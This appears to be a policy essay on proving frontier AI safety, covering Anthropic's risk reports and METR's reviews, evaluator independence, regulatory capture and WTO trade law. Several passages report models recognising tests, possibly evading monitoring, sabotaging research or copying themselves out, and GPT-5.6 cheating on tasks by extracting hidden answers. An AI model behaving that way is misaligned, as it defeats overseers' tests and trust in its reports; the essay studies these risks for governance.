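A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, so even many clean test runs may not show how it would behave in real use. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR agreed, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more undetected.

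Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had given too little weight to signs that their surroundings were real. A model that takes more risks when it believes its actions have no real consequences can do real damage if it is wrong.

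After a model's release, people also connect it to other software, give it longer tasks and find better ways of instructing it. Buhl and colleagues suggest building in a margin, for example by assuming a year of expected improvements from better tools and instructions. Once the model exceeds the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. This is sensible, but it requires predicting how much a year of improvements will add, and forecasts of AI progress have often been too low.

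The statistics are least reliable against adversaries. The rule of three assumes that each conversation is a random draw, but an attacker searches for an input that works and can share it with others. A weakness that appears in one random conversation in ten million may therefore turn up every day once someone has found it. Testers have to search as hard as attackers do, but Clymer and colleagues note that a model's users may together spend far more effort getting around its safeguards than its evaluators did.

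A good average score can also conceal a model's worst behaviour, and a claim of trustworthiness depends on that behaviour. Clymer and colleagues warn of rare inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically. Such an input may never come up in testing but still be common enough to occur in use.

Developers have tried to examine more than models' behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

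Evidence from actual use avoids some of these problems. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Developers can't gather that evidence if they must prove safety before release, unless the regulator lets them start with a small group of users and widen access in stages. The EU's 1990 directive similarly required larger field trials to build on smaller ones.

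### What companies now require of themselves

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of a safety argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The company has since published longer reports, including one of 186 pages in August 2026.

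The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI made safety cases part of its own procedures. Under the policy in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

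This policy goes further than any American law in force, because it applies before release and a model can fail. But OpenAI sets the standard, supplies the evidence, decides whether the evidence is good enough, and can change the policy. The scientists at Asilomar had similar control over the rules for their own experiments.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The fullest public example of outsiders judging such an argument concerns Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that only its staff used. A long section deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model working inside Anthropic might, for example, sabotage safety research or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this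 as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims:

| | Anthropic's claim, in short |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading checks on their behaviour |
| 2 | The expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely |
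| 4 | The expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3 |
| 7 | The company has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low |

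For claim 3, Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it had tried to train misaligned models, details of how it trained the new models, and tests of the new models' behaviour.

Claim 1 matters more than its place in a list of eight suggests, because if a model can secretly evade checks, passing tests no longer shows that it is well behaved, and a lack of alarms from monitors no longer shows that the safeguards work. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 10% and the chance that safeguards would fail at 10%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1%. If there is also a 10% chance that claim 1 is false, and each of the other chances would then be 50%, the risk becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25%, or 3.4%. Doubt about one claim can therefore more than triple a risk that seemed to have two separate protections.

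Anthropic acknowledged this weakness. It warned, among other things, that models may evade checks better and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. This resembles a deference argument, but it offers little support when Claude's trustworthiness is what is being assessed.

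Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

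A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it. When the burden of proof is on the developer, the result depends on that argument. METR's review would have given little help to a regulator that had to show Anthropic's models were dangerous, but it would have counted heavily against release if Anthropic had to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence.

METR found the argument from limited ability persuasive, but that argument will be the first to stop holding, because it has to be made again for each stronger model. In June, METR had been unable to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability with its own tasks. Better safeguards or better evidence of trustworthiness would last longer, but METR found those parts weak. Its review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a deeper investigation might have reached a different view of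 the safeguards and the evidence of trustworthiness.

METR, which had much more access, came to a similar conclusion about another danger, that models could speed up AI research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote that threshold itself and had revised it since its previous report.

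### A number, an argument or a checklist

A regulator that wanted developers to prove safety today could ask them to show that the risk is below a set number, to make a convincing argument, or to list the steps they have completed. Anthropic's August report would do better under some of these standards than others.

| Standard | What the developer must show | How the August report would fare |
|---|---|---|
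| Numerical limit | The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below a set figure | Unclear, because nobody can reliably convert "low" into a figure |
| Structured argument | The reasoning and evidence convince reviewers | Passes if they need only think the risk is probably low, fails if they must be confident |
| Checklist | The developer has run named tests and installed named safeguards | Probably passes |

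A numerical limit is useful because it makes politicians decide how much risk is acceptable, which the EU's GM food law never did. But the published figures differ widely. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while the model is in use, and Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the model is in use for a year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter than the first. Proving from experience alone that a model meets the second limit would take about 30 million independent years without such an event.

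Numbers are more useful for the measurable parts of an argument. For instance, a regulator could require a monitor to catch at least 99% of the attacks that testers plant, or require the red team to spend a minimum number of hours on each safeguard.

Checklists are the easiest standard to enforce, because checking whether a document exists doesn't require understanding the model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Management standards work similarly. OpenAI used one, ISO 42001, in designing the framework it follows under California and EU law.

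But a company can complete a checklist without removing the danger. If an inspector had asked Anthropic whether it ran its cybersecurity tests in a closed environment, the company would have said yes and believed it. Regulators in older industries turned to safety cases because design rules had the same weakness and gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover.

A developer who makes a structured argument has to explain why its evidence is enough, and a reviewer can find the step that fails, as METR did. This approach also depends on the reviewer's judgment. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even though most practitioners believe in them, and that critics say they give false assurance. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which explains why the system may be dangerous,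 so that they can weigh the developer's argument against an opposing one.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests, and that the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and shared standards can develop.

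Her objection is a strong argument against treating a safety case as proof, but a weaker one against requiring a safety case, because a company that has to defend specific claims can't keep them vague. A regulator could start with a checklist of the evidence every application must contain, set numerical limits for the parts that testers can measure, and let reviewers judge the argument as a whole. Clymer and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which flexible guidelines become fixed standards where the science is good enough.

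The law would still have to state how sure the reviewers must be. Based on METR's assessment, a regulator could have let Anthropic keep using its July models if the law accepted a best guess, but would have had to stop their use if the law required confidence.

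## 2025 to 2026: who checks AI developers' evidence

METR could judge Anthropic's August risk report in detail because Anthropic let it read material omitted from the public version. No American law entitled METR to see that material, and most outside checks on frontier models depend on the same kind of permission. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of these models. Several of them work for evaluators that would gain business if audits became compulsory, but they also know evaluators' contracts with developers first-hand.

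### Who tests frontier models

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses, plus what the law requires | Only if management agrees |
| METR, a non-profit | Donors, plus a small EU contract | The developer | What its agreement with the developer allows | No |
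| Commercial evaluators, such as Irregular | Mainly the developers | The developer | What the contract allows | No |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British taxpayers | The developer, voluntarily | Some methods and results | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | American taxpayers | The developer, voluntarily | Little so far | Not by itself, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic's withdrawal in June |
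| European AI Office | The EU budget | The AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access | Findings without trade secrets | Yes, through the Commission |

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI has much less. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds AI evaluation, says both institutes and the European AI Office need outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". METR advises the AI Office under contract and receives money from the British institute. Governments therefore rely partly on an evaluator that depends on the companies for access.

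At the start of 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its answers. They seldom had more than a few weeks to do this, and often had only days. Some developers also refused to rule out training on the evaluators' questions, which could make later test results unreliable.

### What the contracts allow

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation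 as "robust formal oversight".

Anthropic had even broader power over METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It could redact sensitive details or veto the whole review. METR reworded one minor point. METR had been free to say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. It wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

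These terms did little visible harm in either case, but two published reviews cannot show how often a veto matters. American entomologists faced a similar problem with GM maize, because readers could not see the studies that seed companies had refused to allow. An evaluator that wants to test the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

Independent funding removes part of that pressure. METR takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was then open to gifts from such employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months,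 so an evaluator can now grow without charging the companies.

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows what can go wrong when a developer funds a test of its own models. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch now relies mainly on donors. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Donors can have ties to AI developers too. The foundation's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

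### How companies influence their regulators

Capture means steering a regulator, or its evidence, toward the interests of a group with a stake in the decision. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts named agenda-setting (15 of the 17), advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9) as channels of industry influence. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. These are experts' concerns, and interviews are poor evidence of how often capture happens.

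A burden of proof makes information the most important channel for regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. Policymakers then seek advice from the companies they are supposed to regulate.

A survey at Anthropic shows how a developer's evidence can change before outsiders see it. The company asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five at first said this was likely or already possible. When Anthropic followed up with those five, they all changed their answers, and the company reported zero out of 16. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR thought it might also have pressured the employees. METR could raise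 this concern only because Anthropic had disclosed the original answers.

People also move between the companies and the bodies that check them. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) joined Anthropic in 2025. Under her leadership, the institute had tested an Anthropic model before its release. As with the EFSA official who went to Syngenta, her move is not evidence that any test was lenient. Others have gone the opposite way. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing.

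Few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model, so evaluators would be short of staff if they were banned from hiring company employees. Barnes also wrote that the companies' soaring pay made it harder for METR to recruit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between companies and evaluators in either direction. Evaluators would lose some good candidates, but companies would find job offers less useful as a way to reward them.

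Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the start of 2026. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The AI industry is therefore funding both sides, though the opponents of strict state laws had a large head start. The size of these donations is evidence of how much the donors care about these laws, but not of how many votes the money changed.

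Companies can also help write the standard they will have to meet. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it and took comments from about 1,000 participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had separate workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had far less access. The drafters needed developers' knowledge of what is technically possible, but unequal access makes it harder to tell good technical advice from lobbying.

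Under the final code, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, which is more than any American law now requires. They can be excused if they cannot find qualified evaluators, and because so few evaluators are qualified, that exception could matter. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

### Secret tests and political favours

Governments can also misuse a testing system. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished its voluntary, unpublished framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but would not say when companies would start using it.

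The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the text under freedom of information law and then sued, alleging that the secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). That month it also reached an agreement with the group over further documents. On 30 October it refused to produce the key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

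The refusal covered 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the seven-page framework itself. The non-profit had also asked which organisations the government counts as "trusted partners" and what legal authority the framework relies on.

Some secrecy is necessary, because published questions about biological weapons could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. But evaluators can keep the questions secret and publish the rules. In a post that UK AISI summarises, a Canadian government institute recommends roughly this approach, with evaluators explaining a test's purpose and method and withholding only the sensitive details. Seven pages can hardly hold a large bank of test questions, but they could include the standard of proof a developer has to meet.

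Suppose two companies submit models with the same test results, and the government clears one in a week and the other in six weeks. Public criteria and deadlines would let the second company challenge the delay. Without them, it cannot show that the government treated it differently, and it may decide that praising the president would help it more than improving its safeguards. There is no public evidence that anyone has traded an approval for a favour. But the secrecy makes such a trade impossible to rule out, and the June order against Anthropic had already raised doubts about the administration's motives.

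### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

A common objection is that large developers want regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. The cost of proving safety is largely fixed. If an application costs $5 million, a company with $500 million in yearly revenue spends 1% of it, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.01%. GM crops offer some support for the objection, since multinationals ran most of Europe's field trials.

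*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly on these grounds. It adds that other groups besides AI companies might capture such a regulator. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies may all want to slow a technology that threatens their income. If the regulator could block a model for safety reasons, they would lobby it too. A freeze on GM crops could similarly suit farmers who feared American competition.

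Audit and testing requirements may favour large companies, though supporters usually reply that lawmakers can exempt small ones. Illinois's new law, for example, will require independent audits from 2028 only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought California's SB 1047, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them from competition. Exemptions work well for start-ups but less well for a mid-sized developer just above the threshold, which would face the same requirements as Google with far less money. A regulator could help by paying for part of the testing.

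### Remedies

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, making it harder for developers to choose what the evaluators see. Two short exercises suggest that this would produce useful evidence. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, reported doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed weaknesses the companies had not known about.

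Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may start to share their views, so an agency would have to rotate them. Embedding evaluators also wouldn't prevent political favours, because they would answer to the same administration that keeps its framework secret. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid concentrating power in one institution.

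Private auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and a harsh audit could have cost it both. The Illinois law requires developers to hire their own auditors, which leaves much of that problem in place. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund instead, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start it. The Forum is the companies' industry body, so they could still influence which evaluators got the money unless someone else ran the fund.

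Insurers could also pay, since they lose money when an auditor understates a risk. But an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for studying a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed that limit.

The best evidence for letting a regulator assign auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory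 was within the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment alone achieved. It worked partly because a chimney could be measured again, but a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer cannot be rechecked. Assigning evaluators at random would also be difficult, because there are only a handful and each specialises in a few dangers. A regulator could still use the method for measurable claims, such as how often a filter blocks requests for help with a weapon.

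Requiring AI developers to register tests in advance, as EFSA already does for studies of GM crops, would help keep unfavourable results from disappearing. Developers run so many tests that registering all of them would be pointless. A law could cover only the tests a developer intends to use as proof of safety, and require it to state beforehand how it will score them.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 shows how much scoring choices can change a result. METR estimates the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails half the time. GPT-5.6 often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden answers. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, excluding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three estimates but trusted none of them. A developer that wanted its model to look incapable of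 dangerous work could have published only the lowest, and without a registered plan, outsiders would not have known that it had chosen among scoring methods.

Registration would also need to keep the test questions from the developer. In AVERI's pilot with Google, the company could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to MINT Research. A regulator could keep the questions and the scoring plan confidential until the tests were over.

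## 2025 to 2026: trade pressure on AI rules

Most frontier developers are American, so any other government that makes them prove their models are safe before release restricts American exports. The United States took the EU to the World Trade Organization over GM crops in 2003 and won much of its case. A complaint about AI would rest on different agreements, and the United States now has faster ways to apply pressure.

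### One ban, several agreements

An imaginary EU law bars every new frontier model until its developer proves to an EU authority that the model is safe. An American company wants to sell its latest model as an online service and inside a household robot. The authority finds the company's evidence inconclusive, so both products stay off the EU market.

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), which decided the GM case, would generally not apply. It covers measures against pests, diseases, and additives, contaminants or toxins in food and feed. A model that helps someone break into a computer network is none of these. The EU would therefore not need to support its ban with a risk assessment, which the governments with safeguard bans on GM crops had lacked. It would also lose the right to act provisionally when evidence is insufficient,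 and would not have the accompanying duty to look for better evidence.

Other trade rules would cover different parts of the ban:

| What the EU does | Where the rule is | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Bars the robot | Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) | The ban restricts trade no more than necessary |
| Takes a long time to assess the robot | The same agreement | The authority works "as expeditiously as possible" |
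| Bars the online service | General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) | The EU never promised to open this market, or an exception applies |
| Demands the source code | Some newer trade deals | The demand falls within an exception for regulators |

### The model inside a robot

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to all kinds of products. Governments may set mandatory requirements for legitimate purposes, including national security and human health or safety, but the requirements must not restrict trade more than necessary. Governments must consider the available scientific and technical information, but unlike the SPS Agreement, the agreement does not forbid measures that lack sufficient scientific evidence.

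The rules on approval procedures are more demanding. The EU authority could be no stricter than necessary to gain "adequate confidence" in the robot. It would have to publish its normal processing time, tell the company exactly what was missing from its application, and explain any delay on request. GM seed companies got little of this in 1999. The EU could defend a strict test more easily than a freeze in which nobody rules on applications.

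Two further provisions suit AI well. If a company changes an approved product, the authority may check only what it needs to remain confident in the product, which would make frequent model updates manageable. Governments must also drop or loosen a requirement if circumstances change and a less strict one would be enough. Better safeguards could therefore oblige the EU to relax its ban, even if no developer had fully proved its model safe.

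### The model supplied online

Lawyers have not settled whether an AI model is a good or a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues against treating generative AI as a good. In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine (2024) thinks AI can be either, but focuses on the services agreement because the EU prefers to classify digital products as services.

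A country's duty to open a services market depends on the promises in its schedule. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, only about 30% of WTO members' market-access commitments on services supplied across borders have no limitations. The EU promised in the 1990s to open its market in computer services, and a panel would have to decide whether a general-purpose AI model counts as a computer service. If it doesn't, the ban on the online service would face few obstacles under this agreement.

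If it does, the leading precedent favours the United States, even though it lost that case. Antigua and Barbuda had challenged American laws against remote gambling, and in 2005 the WTO Appellate Body held that a ban on remote supply was a prohibited limit on the number of suppliers. Pauwelyn (2005), in *WTO Softens Earlier Condemnation of U.S. Ban on Internet Gambling*, warned that the same logic could make a driving test for taxi drivers a forbidden quota, because the test keeps out drivers who fail. A safety test for AI likewise keeps out models that fail. Critics of the ruling argue that a ban that treats everyone alike is not a quota in any ordinary sense.

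The EU would then need an exception. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* allows measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health, or to enforce safety laws. The public order exception applies only if there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. According to Sekine, a panel would weigh the importance of the interest, how much the ban helps protect it, and how much the ban restricts trade.

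The American government would have to propose a milder alternative. It could point to the limited release it arranged for GPT-5.6, and the EU would have to show why that would not protect Europeans well enough. The EU would have a good case if the developer's own tests showed that the model could break into well-protected systems. Its case would be harder to make if the only concern was that nobody could rule out a loss of control, because the EU could not easily show how much the ban reduced that risk. EU law can put the burden of proof on the developer, but in a WTO case the EU would have to justify using the exception.

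The EU would also have to treat foreign and European companies alike. The Appellate Body accepted that the American gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that a law on horse racing treated foreign betting companies the same as American ones. The EU could lose for the same reason if it approved a French developer in a month but kept an American company with evidence at least as good waiting a year.

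The most relevant part of the separate national security exception covers only action taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". Sekine doubts that it would cover the EU's AI Act in peacetime.

*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) found that the AI Act's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with both agreements, while Sekine concluded that the exceptions could justify the Act. These findings are compatible because a country needs an exception only if it has broken a rule.

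A country can keep its ban on the online service even after a final defeat, because it can withdraw a promise to open a services market if it compensates the members affected. The United States began that procedure for gambling in 2007 instead of letting foreign betting sites in.

### Demands for source code

Some newer trade deals limit what regulators can demand to see. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prohibits governments from requiring access to a program's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of sale. Regulators may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if they protect it from disclosure.

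A Canadian regulator could probably legally demand the code of one suspicious model. If it demanded the code of every model before release, developers could argue that this was a general condition of sale, not a specific examination. It is also unclear whether the clause protects a model's weights, since no programmer wrote them as code. Evaluators can do much of their work without the code, by testing the model and reading its reasoning, so these clauses obstruct some safety checks but not most.

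The EU has no such agreement with the United States. Its deal with Japan has a source-code clause with exceptions. A footnote to the deal's newer rules on data flows confirms that either side may require AI products to pass conformity checks before sale, which Sekine reads as a power both sides already had.

### An appeal that nobody can hear

The GM case ended with a ruling that WTO members adopted, but a similar case today might never reach that stage. The Appellate Body has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the case then stops without a binding result.

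On 24 November 2026 the United States again blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 members had backed the proposal to make the appointments, which Colombia introduced for the 102nd time. The United States replied that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples of this. The EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

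At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to rule on extra American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States had imposed them under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that it considers unfair. The United States blocked the request, which WTO rules allow a member to do once. If Brazil asks again and wins, the United States can still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

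The EU could therefore keep an AI ban after losing a WTO case to the United States, but it could not get a binding ruling against American tariffs either. That favours the country with more economic leverage. WTO rules limit retaliation to the value of the lost trade, so the United States could penalise only $116.8 million of European goods a year over hormone-treated beef. Americans bought roughly $600 billion of goods from the EU in 2024. If sales held up, an extra ten-point tariff on all of them would come to about $60 billion a year, some 500 times the amount in the beef case.

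### American demands on EU digital rules

Some American pressure has been directly about AI. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In April the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models.

Most of the trade threats have concerned laws other than AI rules, mainly the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms; the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other online risks; and national taxes on digital services. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries that kept such rules with tariffs and limits on American chip exports.

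A trade deal reached in July 2025 at Trump's golf resort in Scotland did not settle the dispute. The European Parliament approved the deal in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151, accepting American tariffs of up to 15% on most European exports. Stan (2026) reported in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that Washington had explicitly linked any further tariff relief to how the EU enforced its two digital laws.

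The threats continued after the vote. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, American lawmakers urged a Section 301 investigation of both digital laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). That month the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and the US Trade Representative said the fine jeopardised the trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*).

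Politico, citing two unnamed people, reported that in October the Commission told EU governments the United States would not lower its steel tariffs unless the EU softened its enforcement of that act (quoted on social media by Penfrat, 2026). The Commission declined to comment. By late November EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which also relied on Politico.

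### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

While these threats continued, the EU postponed some of its AI rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems are used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

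Europeans had their own reasons for this, besides any pressure from Washington. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the aims as reducing the regulatory burden and fixing acknowledged problems in applying the Act. One problem was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Commission originally proposed starting the rules six or twelve months after those standards or equivalent guidance became available, with final deadlines in case they came late, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Lawmakers instead set fixed dates for the rules to start.

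In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also wanted parts of the Act delayed.

European governments had weakened the AI Act's burden of proof well before Trump returned to office. The Parliament's early version would have required developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other systems are built, to "demonstrate" that they had reduced foreseeable risks. The final text requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and mitigate those risks, but drops the word "demonstrate". Sekine attributes the softer wording to France, Germany and Italy, which feared in 2023 that strict rules would hold back Europe's AI companies.

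When Washington and European industry want the same thing, we cannot tell from the result which of them caused it. Cases where they disagreed are more informative. The EU kept the obligations it places on providers of general-purpose models, a market that American companies dominate, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule in August 2026. The Commission also fined Google despite the threats. European companies, however, got the delay to the high-risk rules that they had asked for.

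The EU's laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains followed a similar course. The EU had already cut them back under pressure from businesses, but in August 2026 the United States said the cuts did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

The delay would probably have happened without American tariffs, though the tariffs may have made it easier to agree on. Trade pressure could have a larger but less visible effect on enforcement. The Commission decides which investigations to open and how large a fine to seek, and it does not have to announce when it drops a case to protect a steel deal.

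### When the developers' own government restricts a model

European regulators had no part in the June 2026 export order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and they could not have reversed it. Trade law would have given their governments little help. The WTO's ban on export quotas covers goods, while its services agreement mainly concerns access for foreign suppliers. The United States would also invoke national security, and has long maintained that each country judges its own security interests. A chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law* argues that the exceptions for public morals and security could protect sanctions against another country's harmful AI policies. A government could use the same exceptions to defend an export restriction, although the narrow wording on emergencies would still be a problem.

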